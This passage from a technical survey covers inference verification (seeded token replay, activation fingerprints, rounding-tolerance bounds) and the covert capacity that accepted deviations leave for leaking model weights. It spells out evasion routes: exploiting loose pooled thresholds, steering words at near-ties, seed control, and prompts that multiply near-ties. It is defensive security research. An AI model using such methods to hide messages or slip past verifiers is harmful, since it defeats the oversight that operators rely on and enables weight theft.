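The main result, an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, is the ordinary AUC, which averages over all false-positive rates. A verifier that must keep false accusations rare needs somewhat more text, though even 1,000 tokens is only a page or two.

A single token is weak evidence because most tokens match whatever the prover does. In most honest set-ups, over 98% of tokens matched, and the full honest range was 95% to nearly 100%. The 4-bit models matched on 92–93% of tokens. Even with the wrong seed, 76–85% matched, because at most positions in ordinary text one candidate is so likely that the random draw makes no difference. The size of the mismatches helps to distinguish these cases. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average score was below 0.005 when an honest prover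 used the verifier's own set-up, compared with 0.05 with 4-bit quantization and 0.27 with the wrong seed.

A tolerance that ignores the seed is much easier to satisfy. Karvonen and colleagues compared Token-DiFR with cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the served tokens are on average under the model. Serving a cheaper model normally shifts that average. When they adjusted the cheaper model's temperature until its average matched that of honest output, cross-entropy detected the substitution hardly better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected it.

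### Whose noise counts as honest

The verifier calibrates the threshold τ by collecting results from set-ups it considers honest and setting the limit just beyond them. The tolerance therefore depends on which set-ups the verifier includes.

For the two smaller models, pooling honest results from several GPU types and programs barely reduced accuracy. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, however, a verifier that had to accept results from both A100s and H200s could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the declared 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough when the prover and verifier used the same GPU type, parallelism and software.

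The pooled threshold also failed to detect a deliberately planted bug. At 1% of positions, the buggy software picked at random between the top two tokens. This is a fair stand-in for a covert sender, who would also choose between likely tokens for reasons unrelated to the seed. Averaging the scores missed the bug, but combining them in a way that counted only the rarest, largest gaps detected it with 10,000 tokens. So the size of the accepted set depends on the statistic as well as the threshold, and a verifier can compute several statistics from one re-run with almost no extra computation.

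Karvonen and colleagues left one honest set-up out of their main analysis because it was too noisy. Running Qwen3-30B-A3B through Hugging Face Transformers instead of vLLM gave an average score of 0.06, slightly above the 0.05 for 4-bit quantization, so any threshold on the average that accepted this set-up would also have accepted the quantized model. They say that the user has to decide which differences to treat as noise. As a simpler way to calibrate, they suggest introducing a small known error, such as storing some intermediate results in 8 bits, and accepting anything no worse. This is convenient for checking the quality of a commercial service, but it may accept larger differences than honest rounding produces, and a covert sender could exploit the extra tolerance.

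Setting one threshold for several GPU types gives the most unneeded tolerance to the prover whose rounding differs least from the verifier's. With the verifier on an H200, only one token in 1,000 scored above 0.01 when the prover also used an H200, but one in 1,000 scored above 4.02 when the prover used an A100. A threshold wide enough for the A100 therefore gives a prover with H200s extra tolerance that it can use for deliberate choices. The test doesn't flag unusually close agreement, because an honest prover with the same equipment as the verifier would also produce it. If the prover has to declare its GPU type, the verifier can calibrate for that type alone and remove most of the extra tolerance.

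High scores can also have innocent causes. Karvonen and colleagues queried five public services that run Llama 3.1 8B, with the temperature at zero so that no seed was needed. Two of the services that scored high used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. These providers were running a different computation from the verifier's, which a tolerance for rounding should not have to cover.

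### Fingerprints of activations

A verifier can learn little about a computation from its output tokens, since quite different logits can lead to the same token. It can learn more from the model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. Activations are too large to store in full, so some schemes record a compressed fingerprint of them.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest values of the last layer's output once every 32 tokens. Rounding distorts large values less than small ones, which are often what remains after two larger numbers nearly cancel. The prover encodes the positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 for the full activations.

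To check a fingerprint, the verifier recomputes the values by prefill and compares them in two parts: the exponent, which gives a number's scale, and the mantissa, which gives its digits. In BF16 the stored mantissa has 128 possible settings. These were the largest deviations in honest runs across different GPUs and attention kernels, next to the published thresholds:

| Measure | Largest honest deviation | Rejected above |
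|---|---|---|
| Exponents that differ, out of 128 | 28 | 90 |
| Mean mantissa difference, in steps | 6.30 | 10 |
| Median mantissa difference, in steps | 4 | 8 |

The mantissa limits are fairly close to the extremes seen in honest runs, although a mean difference of 10 steps is still about 4–8% of a value's size. The exponent limit is much looser. The check counts how many exponents differ but not by how much, so the published version would accept a fingerprint in which most values were wrong by any amount.

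These thresholds worked well against careless cheating. In tests with up to 2,000 prompts, TOPLOC accepted every honest run and rejected every run with a different model, an altered prompt or BF16 in place of FP32. But Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between BF16 and 8-bit arithmetic. Badash and colleagues object that such heuristics have no formal guarantee and that nobody has shown they hold against an adversary.

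Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, compresses the activations differently. The prover multiplies the activation vector a, which has thousands of entries, by a random matrix P with only a few rows (2, 8 or 32 in some of the tests), and records the short vector Pa. The verifier multiplies its own activations â by the same P and measures the distance ‖Pa − Pâ‖. Such random projections approximately preserve distances, so if a and â are far apart, Pa and Pâ usually are too. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9997, and four separated the batches perfectly. Activation-DiFR also needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

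It needs so few tokens because activations differ slightly even where the chosen word is the same. But the compression enlarges the accepted set. Many different activation vectors have the same short version, so a distance of zero doesn't prove that the originals were identical. An accidental difference is very unlikely to vanish in this way, but Karvonen and colleagues tested misconfigured systems, not deviations designed to be hidden by the compression.

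### Why a matching fingerprint doesn't authenticate the text

Fingerprints have a more basic limitation, which would remain even if all the arithmetic were exact. The verifier feeds the served text into the model and checks whether the activations match the recorded fingerprint. A prover could take any text, even one written by hand, run the declared model over it once and record a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues call this a proof of "reconstructability" rather than authentic generation, because it shows that the declared model processed the text but not that the model's sampler produced it.

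Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a provider has a small, cheap model write the answer and uses the large model only to produce the fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such a provider would still have to run the large model and so would lose the savings. That seems only partly right, because the fingerprint needs only prefill, which is much cheaper than decode.

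A sender of covert signals who controls the wording could run the declared model honestly over the finished text, and even the strictest fingerprint check would pass. Only the seeded token check restricts the choice of words, which is why Rinberg and colleagues use it against weight theft. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining the two methods where the stakes are high, with the token check covering the sampling and the fingerprint covering the computation behind it.

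### What rounding theory permits

Calibration measures how far honest results have deviated so far, while a mathematical bound gives the furthest they could deviate. A verifier who rejects only results outside the bound will never reject an honest prover's result, provided the prover's arithmetic fits the bound's assumptions. *TAO* ("tolerance-aware optimistic verification"; Yao, Su and colleagues, EuroSys 2026) uses both approaches. It sets a tolerance for each operator (a basic function such as a matrix multiplication) rather than bounding the error of the whole model at once.

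The bound starts from a standard description of rounding. A computer's addition returns the exact sum multiplied by (1 + e), where e is at most u in size. For FP32, u is 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. In a running sum with k additions, the first term passes through all k of them and picks up k such factors. Their product can differ from 1 by at most

γ = ku / (1 − ku).

The computed sum of n terms therefore lies within γ × (|x_1| + ... + |x_n|) of the exact sum, with k = n − 1.

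This worst case requires every rounding error to be as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and their total grows with the square root of k. Yao and colleagues use a probabilistic factor of about 4u√k, and the resulting bound holds with probability at least 99.93%.

For a sum of 4,096 terms in FP32, k is 4,095:

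| Bound | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 4,095 × 2^−24 / (1 − 4,095 × 2^−24) | about 2.4 × 10^−4 |
| Probabilistic | 4 × 2^−24 × √4,095 | about 1.5 × 10^−5 |

The probabilistic factor is 16 times smaller than the worst-case one. Each tolerance is its factor times the sum of the terms' absolute values, so it can be large relative to the result when positive and negative terms cancel. For example, if the 4,096 terms each have an absolute value of about 1 and add up to 10, the worst-case tolerance is about 1, or 10% of the result, and the probabilistic one is about 0.06, or 0.6%.

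The worst-case formula holds only while ku is less than 1. In BF16, u is 2^−8, so a running sum of 4,096 terms gives a ku of about 16 and a γ of −1.07, which cannot be an error limit because it is negative. The formula fails from 256 additions onwards, and BF16 sums can also become very inaccurate at about the same point. If a computer adds 4,096 ones in turn and rounds to BF16 each time, the total stops growing at 256.

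Tensor cores avoid this by multiplying BF16 inputs but keeping the running total in FP32, as Badash and colleagues describe. TAO's bounds still don't apply directly, because they assume that each step rounds to the nearest number, whereas tensor cores drop the lowest bits. Dropping bits can cause up to twice as much error per step, and the errors tend not to average out to zero, which undermines the square-root rule. Yao and colleagues ran their tests in FP32 with the reduced-precision shortcuts off, so their results describe more precise arithmetic than most deployed language models use.

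### Measured thresholds and disputes

Real errors are usually far below either bound. To measure them, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and compared every operator's output between each pair of types. For each operator, they recorded percentiles of the differences, including the median, the 90th percentile and the maximum. They took the highest value at each percentile across all inputs and GPU pairs and multiplied it by three as a safety margin.

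In Qwen3-8B, most of the measured errors were between 10^−6 and 10^−5, while the theoretical bounds were mostly between 10^−3 and 10^−2. The measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds and raised no false alarms in tests on 1,000 inputs. But unlike the theoretical bounds, they don't guarantee that an honest result will pass, because rounding errors on new hardware or software could exceed them. They also limit how many entries of an output may deviate by a given amount, but not which entries, so the prover keeps some choice over where the deviations go. A prover that uses only one GPU type is still allowed three times the largest disagreement among all four types.

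TAO is called optimistic because a result stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. The prover first commits to the weights, the structure of the model, the input and the output. A challenger who re-runs the model and finds too large a difference then starts a dispute, which narrows the disagreement to one operator:

1. The prover divides the computation into consecutive parts and commits to the inputs and outputs of each.
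2. The challenger recomputes the parts and names the first whose output exceeds the measured thresholds. By doing so it accepts everything before that part, including the part's input.
3. They repeat the division inside the named part until a single operator remains.
4. The challenger compares the operator's output with the theoretical bound. If the output lies outside, the prover loses. If it lies inside, a committee re-runs the operator and votes by the tighter measured thresholds.

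When each round split the disputed computation in two, disputes over the tested models took 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the computation of an ordinary run of the model. Narrowing the dispute helps because worst-case errors compound from layer to layer, so a bound on a whole deep network would be too loose to be useful. Once both sides agree on an operator's input, the bound only has to cover the rounding inside that operator.

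### Attempts to change the answer

Each operator's allowance is tiny, but a large model has thousands of operators, and a prover might use many allowances together. Yao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the model, the input and all the thresholds. It could add small errors throughout the computation, as long as each stayed within its operator's tolerance, and it counted as a success if the model's top prediction changed to a chosen target. They used 500 inputs with five targets each, or 2,500 attempts, against the theoretical bounds, and 250 inputs, or 1,250 attempts, against the measured thresholds. They divided the targets into five groups, from those closest to the original prediction to those furthest away. The ranges below cover the five groups:

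| Model | Measured thresholds | Probabilistic bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERT-large (text classification) | 0% | 0% | 14.6–58.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (language model) | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 6.4–12.6% |

The highest figure, 58.6%, is for the closest targets on BERT-large. A bound that never accuses an honest prover can therefore offer little protection against a dishonest one. Measured thresholds did much better, and still stopped the attack when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. If the attempts were independent, no successes in 1,250 would suggest, with 95% confidence, that this attack succeeds less than about 0.24% of the time on targets of this kind.

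Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on the kind of target, though. On Qwen3-8B, failed attacks under the measured thresholds narrowed the gap to the closest group of targets by an average of 0.77 logits, only 4.2% of the gap. The typical gap must therefore have been about 18 logits, which at a temperature of 1 makes the original token tens of millions of times as likely as the target. The closest group is the nearest fifth of the whole vocabulary, which still consists mostly of absurd continuations, such as "parliament" instead of "on" after "the cat sat".

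A narrower gap would be easier to close. If the same small errors could shift the gap between the top two tokens by 0.77, they would change the model's choice whenever the second token had more than about 46% of the top token's probability. With thresholds three times looser, the average shift was 2.05, which would be enough if the second token had more than about 13%. Yao and colleagues don't report results for the second most likely token, so this is an extrapolation, but it means that their 0% is weak evidence about whether such errors could switch the model between two sensible words.

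They do recognise that tolerated differences can flip a close choice, and suggest agreeing on a tie-breaking rule in advance, such as alphabetical order. This would settle clear ties. But the rule has to define a near-tie, and two honest runs can fall on opposite sides of that threshold, so the verifier would still have to tolerate some disagreement there.

Later work also limits how far the 0% result generalizes. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models run in BF16 and split among several operators' machines. It found that deviations the size of honest hardware variation could change the output, and that TOPLOC and TAO accepted some of the altered runs.

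### Deviations that leave the answer alone

Deviations too small to change the answer are not necessarily harmless. In TAO, Yao and colleagues argue that what users see rarely depends on the exact bits. In their opening illustration, the system accepts small deviations as long as a picture of a cat still gets the label "cat". This is reasonable for a customer who wants the right label.

TAO's attack tests counted only changed predictions, so even if every attack had failed, the tests would not show that covert signals can't pass. A signal need not change the prediction. If a service returns numerical results, such as token probabilities, an accomplice could read a message in their last digits while every predicted label stayed correct. If it returns only text, the accomplice can't see those digits, and the sender has to signal by choosing between words that the model scores almost equally.

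A prover who wants to steal a model's weights also has different incentives. Yao and colleagues reason that a prover won't bother with carefully designed errors, since finding them costs far more than the fee for answering a request, but a thief isn't motivated by the fee. TAO also deters cheating with a deposit that the prover forfeits if someone proves a violation. A prover whose results all lie within the tolerance has committed no violation, so it keeps the deposit however often the verifier checks.

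## How many hidden bits the accepted deviations can carry

The covert capacity of a tolerance is the largest number of hidden bits that a dishonest prover can pass to an accomplice by choosing among the results that the verifier would accept. If the verifier accepts A different results at some position, they can stand for at most A different messages, so the capacity of that position is

log₂ A bits.

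A position with two acceptable tokens, such as "on" and "beside" in the earlier example, can carry one bit. One with eight can carry three bits, and one with a single acceptable token carries none. The capacity of an answer is the sum of the capacities of its positions. If ten positions have two acceptable tokens each and the rest have only one, the answer can take 2^10 (1,024) forms, so it can hide at most ten bits.

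This limit holds for every method of hiding a message, including ones not yet invented. Rinberg and colleagues chose it because they thought guessing what a capable attacker would do was too risky. Real attacks will usually carry less, because the accomplice also has to work out which choices the sender had.

### Free sampling and seeded replay

If the verifier doesn't know the sampling seed, a sender can replace the random draw with the bits of an encrypted message, which also look random, and still pick each token about as often as the model would. The capacity approaches the entropy of the text, which for one token is

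H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the model's probability for token i. Two equally likely tokens give one bit of entropy, and two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% give 0.47. Rinberg and colleagues prove that no error-free scheme can exceed the entropy. They also restate a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, under which some scheme comes close to that limit without any efficient test noticing, provided that standard cryptography works. If a text had half a bit of entropy per token (an assumed figure), a 500-token answer could hide about 250 bits.

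Seeded replay removes most of this freedom, because the sender can depart from the prescribed token only where rounding could have caused the same change. The capacity then depends on the number of near-ties and how much deviation the verifier accepts at them.

### The exfiltration game

Rinberg and colleagues describe weight theft as a game between a sender (the compromised server), a receiver (the accomplice outside) and a warden (the verifier's test):

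1. The sender and receiver prepare together and may share any secrets they like.
2. The game draws a random seed and a random string of n bits. The string stands in for the weights, which can't be compressed much.
3. The sender sees both and writes a response of at most ℓ tokens.
4. The warden examines the seed and the response. If it flags the response, the attack fails.
5. The receiver reads the response and has to reproduce all n bits.

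A receiver who guessed would succeed with probability 2^−n. The warden's security is measured by the most that any attacker can add to this probability. The warden must also keep its false alarms below a set rate. The receiver knows the seed in one version of the game but not in the other.

The game assumes the trusted log, unpredictable checks and absence of side channels described earlier. It also requires every outgoing message to answer an incoming one, and a verification server that can't leak the weights. The attacker is otherwise very strong, with an accomplice who can write the prompts, send any number of them, and see the model's probabilities for every token. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the accomplice could know these probabilities if the attacker had already stolen a smaller model and was using it to smuggle out a larger one. The attacker might also have trained an imitation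 that is accurate on a few chosen topics.

The paper is inconsistent about the seed. Its main threat model lets outside users set seeds and sampling temperatures, but its appendix on trust requires that no attacker can influence either. The theorems need the appendix's requirement, since the game draws the seed at random. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, 2026) shows that a sender who can choose the seed can use it as a separate channel to send about 32 bits per exchange.

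### A limit for any receiver

The first theorem covers a receiver who knows the seed. The warden estimates how likely it is that an honest run with that seed, including its rounding noise, would have produced the response. It accepts the response only if this probability is at least 2^(−ℓτ), where τ is a threshold in bits per token. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) responses can be that likely. The sender therefore has at most 2^(ℓτ) acceptable responses and can convey at most ℓτ bits. The attacker's advantage over guessing is at most

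(2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2^n.

A 500-token response can carry up to 50 hidden bits if the threshold is 0.1 bits per token. A receiver who needs 100 bits must guess the other 50, and will succeed about once in 10^15 attempts. Rinberg and colleagues think a skilled attacker could get close to the 50-bit limit.

The theorem also bounds the rate of false alarms, but the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. It exceeds 100% whenever τ is below the logarithm of the vocabulary size (17.2 bits for a model with 151,936 tokens), and any useful threshold is far lower. We can only measure how often the warden would accuse an honest prover by testing on honest traffic.

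### A receiver without the seed

For the second version of the game, Rinberg and colleagues simplify the tolerance. At each position the warden accepts q tokens with probability p and only one token otherwise, independently of the other positions. The sender can then convey at most

(p + δ) × log₂ q

bits per token, where δ is a small allowance for luck and searching. The authors suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2 as rough values based on their experiments. The limit is then 0.02 bits per token plus δ, or about ten bits in a 500-token answer.

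The allowance δ accounts for a sender who might try several continuations and keep the one with the most near-ties. The theorem limits the number of tries, which an operator could enforce by requiring a minimum output speed. The randomness for each token must also depend on the tokens before it, so the sender can't work out all the draws in advance. The seed must hold more information than the whole response, or the sender could leak the seed. For 500 tokens, the seed needs about 8,600 bits, or roughly one kilobyte. The true capacity is probably well below the proven limit, because the proof counts every near-tie as a full choice even though a receiver without the seed can't tell where the near-ties were.

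Another theorem in the paper is meant to give a tighter limit, for a sender who must commit to each token before it learns the random draw for the next. The printed formula is

log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1),

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x). For p = 0.02 and q = 2 this gives 0.86 bits per token, which is 43 times the supposedly looser limit.

The mistake comes from a lemma about noisy channels. The formula requires the probability that the receiver gets the wrong symbol, but the paper uses the probability that the symbol is random, 0.98. A random choice between two symbols is right half the time. If the receiver got the wrong bit 98% of the time, it could flip every bit and recover nearly the whole message, which is why the printed formula gives such a high capacity. The correct error rate is (1 − p)(q − 1)/q, or 0.49, and the formula then gives about 0.0003 bits per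 token. This fits the claim of a tighter limit. However, it treats the tokens the sender can't control as fair coin flips, which is a crude model of real text, so the 0.02 figure is safer to use.

### How often a second token is acceptable

The 2% value for p is close to the rate of honest token mismatches in the experiments, but that rate varies. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed 1,000 times to GPT-4o mini, a commercial OpenAI model, and arranged the answers in a tree that branched wherever they diverged. About 5% of the points in the tree were forks, compared with 0.2% in a similar test of Llama-3.1-8B on a local server.

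*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that changing the batch size changed 0.3–1.3% of tokens across five models that always chose the highest-scoring token. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports mismatches at 0.40–1.75% of tokens when four models were replayed with the recorded seed.

But these rates don't measure p directly, because a near-tie doesn't always produce a mismatch. In tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, honest runs mismatched at only about 10–40% of the positions with the narrowest gaps. To tolerate those mismatches, a verifier has to accept a second token at every position with an equally narrow gap, including those where an honest prover would have matched.

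The difference can be large. Chu and colleagues built a system that recomputes a token whenever the top two logits are close. To catch every change caused by batch size, it had to recompute 15% of tokens on one model, 19% on another and 50% on a third. If a verifier accepted the runner-up at all of those positions, p would be 0.15–0.50, giving a capacity of 0.15–0.50 bits per token. No sensible verifier would accept that many, but the example shows that p depends on how many false alarms the verifier tolerates.

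The value of q can also exceed two. In four of the five models that Chu and colleagues tested, the alternative token was always among the top three. In the fifth, a small reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, 88% of the alternatives were in the top eight and about 10% were outside the top fifty. Accepting eight tokens instead of two at a near-tie raises its capacity from one bit to three.

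### What the experiment measured

Rinberg and colleagues also estimated the capacity without the simplified model, by counting how many tokens their test would accept at each position. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens, at a temperature of 1, to 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two Qwen mixture-of-experts models, the larger being Qwen3-30B-A3B.

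Their likelihood score, a version of Token-DiFR, had a flaw. It gave about 0.1% of honest tokens from the largest model the worst possible rating. They therefore added a second test, the token's rank among the model's raw logits, and sorted tokens into three classes:

| Class | Meaning | Bits counted |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Likely enough under the recorded seed | log₂ of the number of tokens that would pass |
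| Suspicious | Unlikely under the seed, but in about the top eight by raw logit | 3 |
| Dangerous | Unlikely under the seed and ranked lower | 17.2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B |

Many thresholds were tested, and only those that marked fewer than 0.5% of honest tokens as suspicious were kept. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the extractable information was less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of 17.2 bits per token, or under 0.086 bits per token. An attack would therefore take at least 200 times as long as it would for a sender who could use every token freely. Results were only slightly worse in further tests with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

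The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10^−2 in the abstract and as 10^−2 per cent in its list of contributions. The second figure is correct, because the plots for this result show the rate in per cent. The test therefore marks about one honest token in 10,000 as dangerous, which is about one false alarm in every 20 answers of 500 tokens. At a rate of 10^−2, it would raise about five false alarms per answer.

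The 0.5% result depends on someone noticing when suspicious tokens, the middle class, become too common. A sender who used only suspicious tokens could convey up to three bits per token, or 17% of the maximum, without producing a dangerous one. Rinberg and colleagues let the operator decide how to add up the evidence. The result also covers only ordinary decoding. Many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give a sender more tokens to choose from.

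Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues report simulated attacks. A sender who knew the seed and kept to near-ties achieved 0.007 to 0.047 bits per token. This is below the 0.086 limit, but the top of that range exceeds the 0.02 suggested for ordinary near-ties. A sender without the seed achieved an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, but couldn't keep to near-ties and was much easier to detect. Both attacks assumed the receiver could see the probabilities of the leading tokens.

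### From bits per token to days

Small rates add up in a large data centre. The estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* rounds the experimental limit up to 0.1 bits per token and applies it to 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so at 40 Mbit/s it would take 200,000 seconds, or 2.3 days. This is a worst case in which every GPU is busy with inference and the attacker controls every answer. The time is inversely proportional to each of the inputs, so halving any one of them doubles it:

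| Change to the estimate | Covert rate | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 Mbit/s | 2.3 days |
| 0.086 bits per token, without rounding up | 34 Mbit/s | 2.7 days |
| 0.02 bits per token | 8 Mbit/s | 12 days |
| 500 tokens per GPU per second | 10 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| 20,000 GPUs | 4 Mbit/s | 23 days |
| Attacker controls 1% of the answers | 0.4 Mbit/s | 231 days |

Rinberg and colleagues arrived at more than 200 days for a model of the same size, with almost the same capacity per token, because they assumed less traffic. In their estimate, an attacker using all of the service's traffic could send one terabyte a day. At 17.2 bits per token, the larger cluster could send about 74 terabytes a day. A 200-fold slowdown would therefore protect the model for only about 2.7 days (200 divided by 74), as in the second row of the table.

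Some secrets are also much smaller than a model's weights. At 0.1 bits per token, six answers of 500 tokens each could carry a 256-bit encryption key. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude that such low rates may delay the theft of weights but don't protect small secrets.

The output text is nevertheless the largest channel that remains in this design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* also considers a prover who fakes hardware failures and hides information in where an answer breaks off. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each failure could carry about 13 bits. The expected 96 failures a day would carry about one kilobit a day, compared with 40 megabits per second through the output tokens.

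### Why tensors have more room than tokens

Tokens are a narrow channel because a model rounds everything it has computed to a single choice of word. The numbers inside the model have far more room, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose that a verifier compares a tensor (an array of numbers) element by element and accepts deviations of up to 4 ULP in either direction. Each element can then take nine values, counting the exact one, so it can carry

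log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits.

If the model represents each token with 4,096 such numbers, a single layer could hold about 13,000 hidden bits per token. That is 130,000 times the 0.1 bits per token estimated for the text. In a 16-bit format, the hidden message would take up a fifth of the tensor. The 4 ULP tolerance is an assumption, but tightening it to 1 ULP would only about halve the capacity, because each element could still take three values and so carry 1.6 bits.

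This room is useful only if someone can read the tensor. Most tensors in inference exist briefly in a GPU's memory and never cross the monitored boundary. The accomplice then sees only the resulting tokens, so the limit on how many bits the text can hide also limits what the sender can convey by altering those tensors.

The calculation does matter when numbers leave the site, as they do when a service returns token probabilities along with the text. Returning these probabilities is becoming less common among large providers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found in August 2026 that Anthropic's main interface did not offer them, that OpenAI did not list them for GPT-5.6, and that Google was phasing them out for Gemini 3. The calculation also matters if a provider sends activation fingerprints to customers. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual size of these fingerprints at 5–20 bytes (40–160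 bits) per token. Only the part of this data that the tolerance leaves free could carry a message, but that part could still hold more than the text can.

A dishonest prover could also hide bits in a stored tensor and have a later job read them, which would pass data from one declared computation to another even if the tensor stays on site. A hash of the saved file wouldn't reveal this, because it doesn't show which of the nine values an honest computation would have produced.

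### Could chosen prompts create more near-ties?

Almost all the rates above come from ordinary chat prompts or standard benchmark questions. An attacker's accomplice can write its own prompts and would look for ones that produce many near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues say they don't know how much this would help, and their values for p and q depend on it.

For the Gumbel-max method, some of the answer follows from the mathematics. Suppose that the verifier accepts any token whose total, meaning its logit plus T times its random number, is within x of the highest total. Token i wins by more than x with probability

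p_i / (p_i + (1 − p_i) e^(x/T)).

Adding this up over all tokens and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least two tokens are acceptable. For small x it is approximately

(x / T) × (1 − Σ p_i²).

The sum Σ p_i² is the chance that two independent draws would pick the same token. Because this sum can't be negative, the share of positions with a second acceptable token is at most x/T for any prompt. For example, at a temperature of 1, if the verifier tolerates a gap of 0.05, at most 5% of positions have a second acceptable token.

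Ordinary text is well below this ceiling. In the earlier tests with the wrong seed, where the two draws were independent, 76–85% of tokens still matched, so 1 − Σ p_i² is about 0.15–0.24 for such text. A perfect choice of prompts could therefore multiply the number of near-ties by about four to seven. If p started at 2%, it would rise to about 8–13%, and the 12 days in the table would shrink to two or three. A prompt that made the rounding errors larger would cause more honest mismatches, but it wouldn't widen the accepted set unless the verifier loosened its threshold in response.

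This ceiling is ten times higher at a temperature of 0.1. At zero, no random draw separates two equal logits, so the number of near-ties depends entirely on the prompt. The available evidence suggests that prompts with one near-tie are easy to find. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) tried 20,000 short random prompts on each of nine small models at a temperature of zero. Between 105 and 1,182 prompts per model, or 0.5–6%, gave different first tokens when repeated three times. They also tested 131 commercial services and found at least one such prompt on 73–78% of them, depending on how extensively they searched.

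These tests covered only the first token of each answer, and a near-tie there adds at most a bit or so to a long answer. An accomplice could request many one-token answers and get up to about one bit from each, but collecting a megabit would take millions of requests.

Such inputs may be harder to build deliberately for large models. *iNNformant* (2021), a study of image classifiers, constructed pictures whose label depended on the type of processor that ran the model. Its search succeeded in 28–70% of attempts on two small datasets but found no such picture for ImageNet, a much larger one. These results don't show whether a prompt could keep a language model close to a tie for hundreds of tokens. A verifier can therefore use the x/T ceiling for answers sampled at ordinary temperatures, but for requests at or near temperature zero it has to count the near-ties in the actual traffic.

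## Whether a patient sender can stay within normal variation

The capacity of a tolerance is the most a sender could hide in one answer without breaching it. How much a sender could hide for months without being noticed is a separate question, because the verifier can compare many answers with an honest server's behavior. If the server writes "on" where the re-run selects "beside", and the two words are nearly tied, the verifier learns almost nothing from that mismatch. But if the server's choices in near-ties start to differ from the re-run's twice as often as before, the verifier has evidence that something has changed.

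Stealing a large model takes a great many answers, and a sender that leaks slowly to look normal needs even more time. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leak. Some finish before anyone can react. Others take days or weeks, and a security team may be able to interrupt them. The slowest take months or years, by which time the stolen model may have lost its value.

### When the verifier may not recognise what it draws

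In the earlier sampling example, 3,200 draws had a 96% chance of exposing a prover who falsified one record in a thousand, if the verifier recognised every false record it drew. If it recognises only one in a hundred of them (an assumed figure), the chance falls to about 3%, or 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^3,200.

This could change the decision of the covert adversary that Cankaya assumes. With a 96% chance of detection, a penalty slightly larger than the expected gain is enough to deter it, but with a 3% chance the penalty must be about 32 times the gain.

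Drawing 100 times as many records would bring the chance back to 96%, and 320,000 records may still be a tiny share of a data centre's traffic. But this works only if honest records never look false. If one in a thousand does, the verifier will flag about three false records among about 320 false alarms. It then has to determine whether the total is higher than honest traffic would produce.

Researchers who study messages hidden in images have faced the same problem. They call it batch steganography when a sender spreads a message over some of many files, and pooled steganalysis when a detector combines the evidence from all of them (*Steganographer Identification*, 2019).

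### How often honest answers mismatch

The simplest test would flag every response that contains a token mismatch. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues measured how honest traffic would fare. They had four open models answer 250 real chatbot prompts, with at most 512 tokens per answer, and replayed the answers with the recorded seed:

| Model | Tokens that mismatched | Responses with a mismatch | Mismatches per response |
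|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

A verifier that used this test would accuse an honest server within its first few answers. Watching for a rise in the share of flagged responses wouldn't help much, because on OLMoE-1B-7B a sender who caused a mismatch in every response would only raise that share from 87% to 100%.

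Mismatches also cluster. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 4.61 mismatches per response. If mismatches were independent and all responses equally long, about 99% of responses would contain at least one, but only 75% did. A verifier that treated each token as independent evidence would therefore be too confident. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues avoid this by counting whole responses.

The last two models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, and they mismatched three to four times as often as the others. This may be because expert routing can amplify rounding differences. But the four models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that the mixture-of-experts architecture is the cause.

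### Mismatches that rounding explains poorly

Fewer than 0.1% of honest tokens mismatched at positions where the top two totals (logit plus random number) were furthest apart, so a mismatch there is much more suspicious than one at a near-tie.

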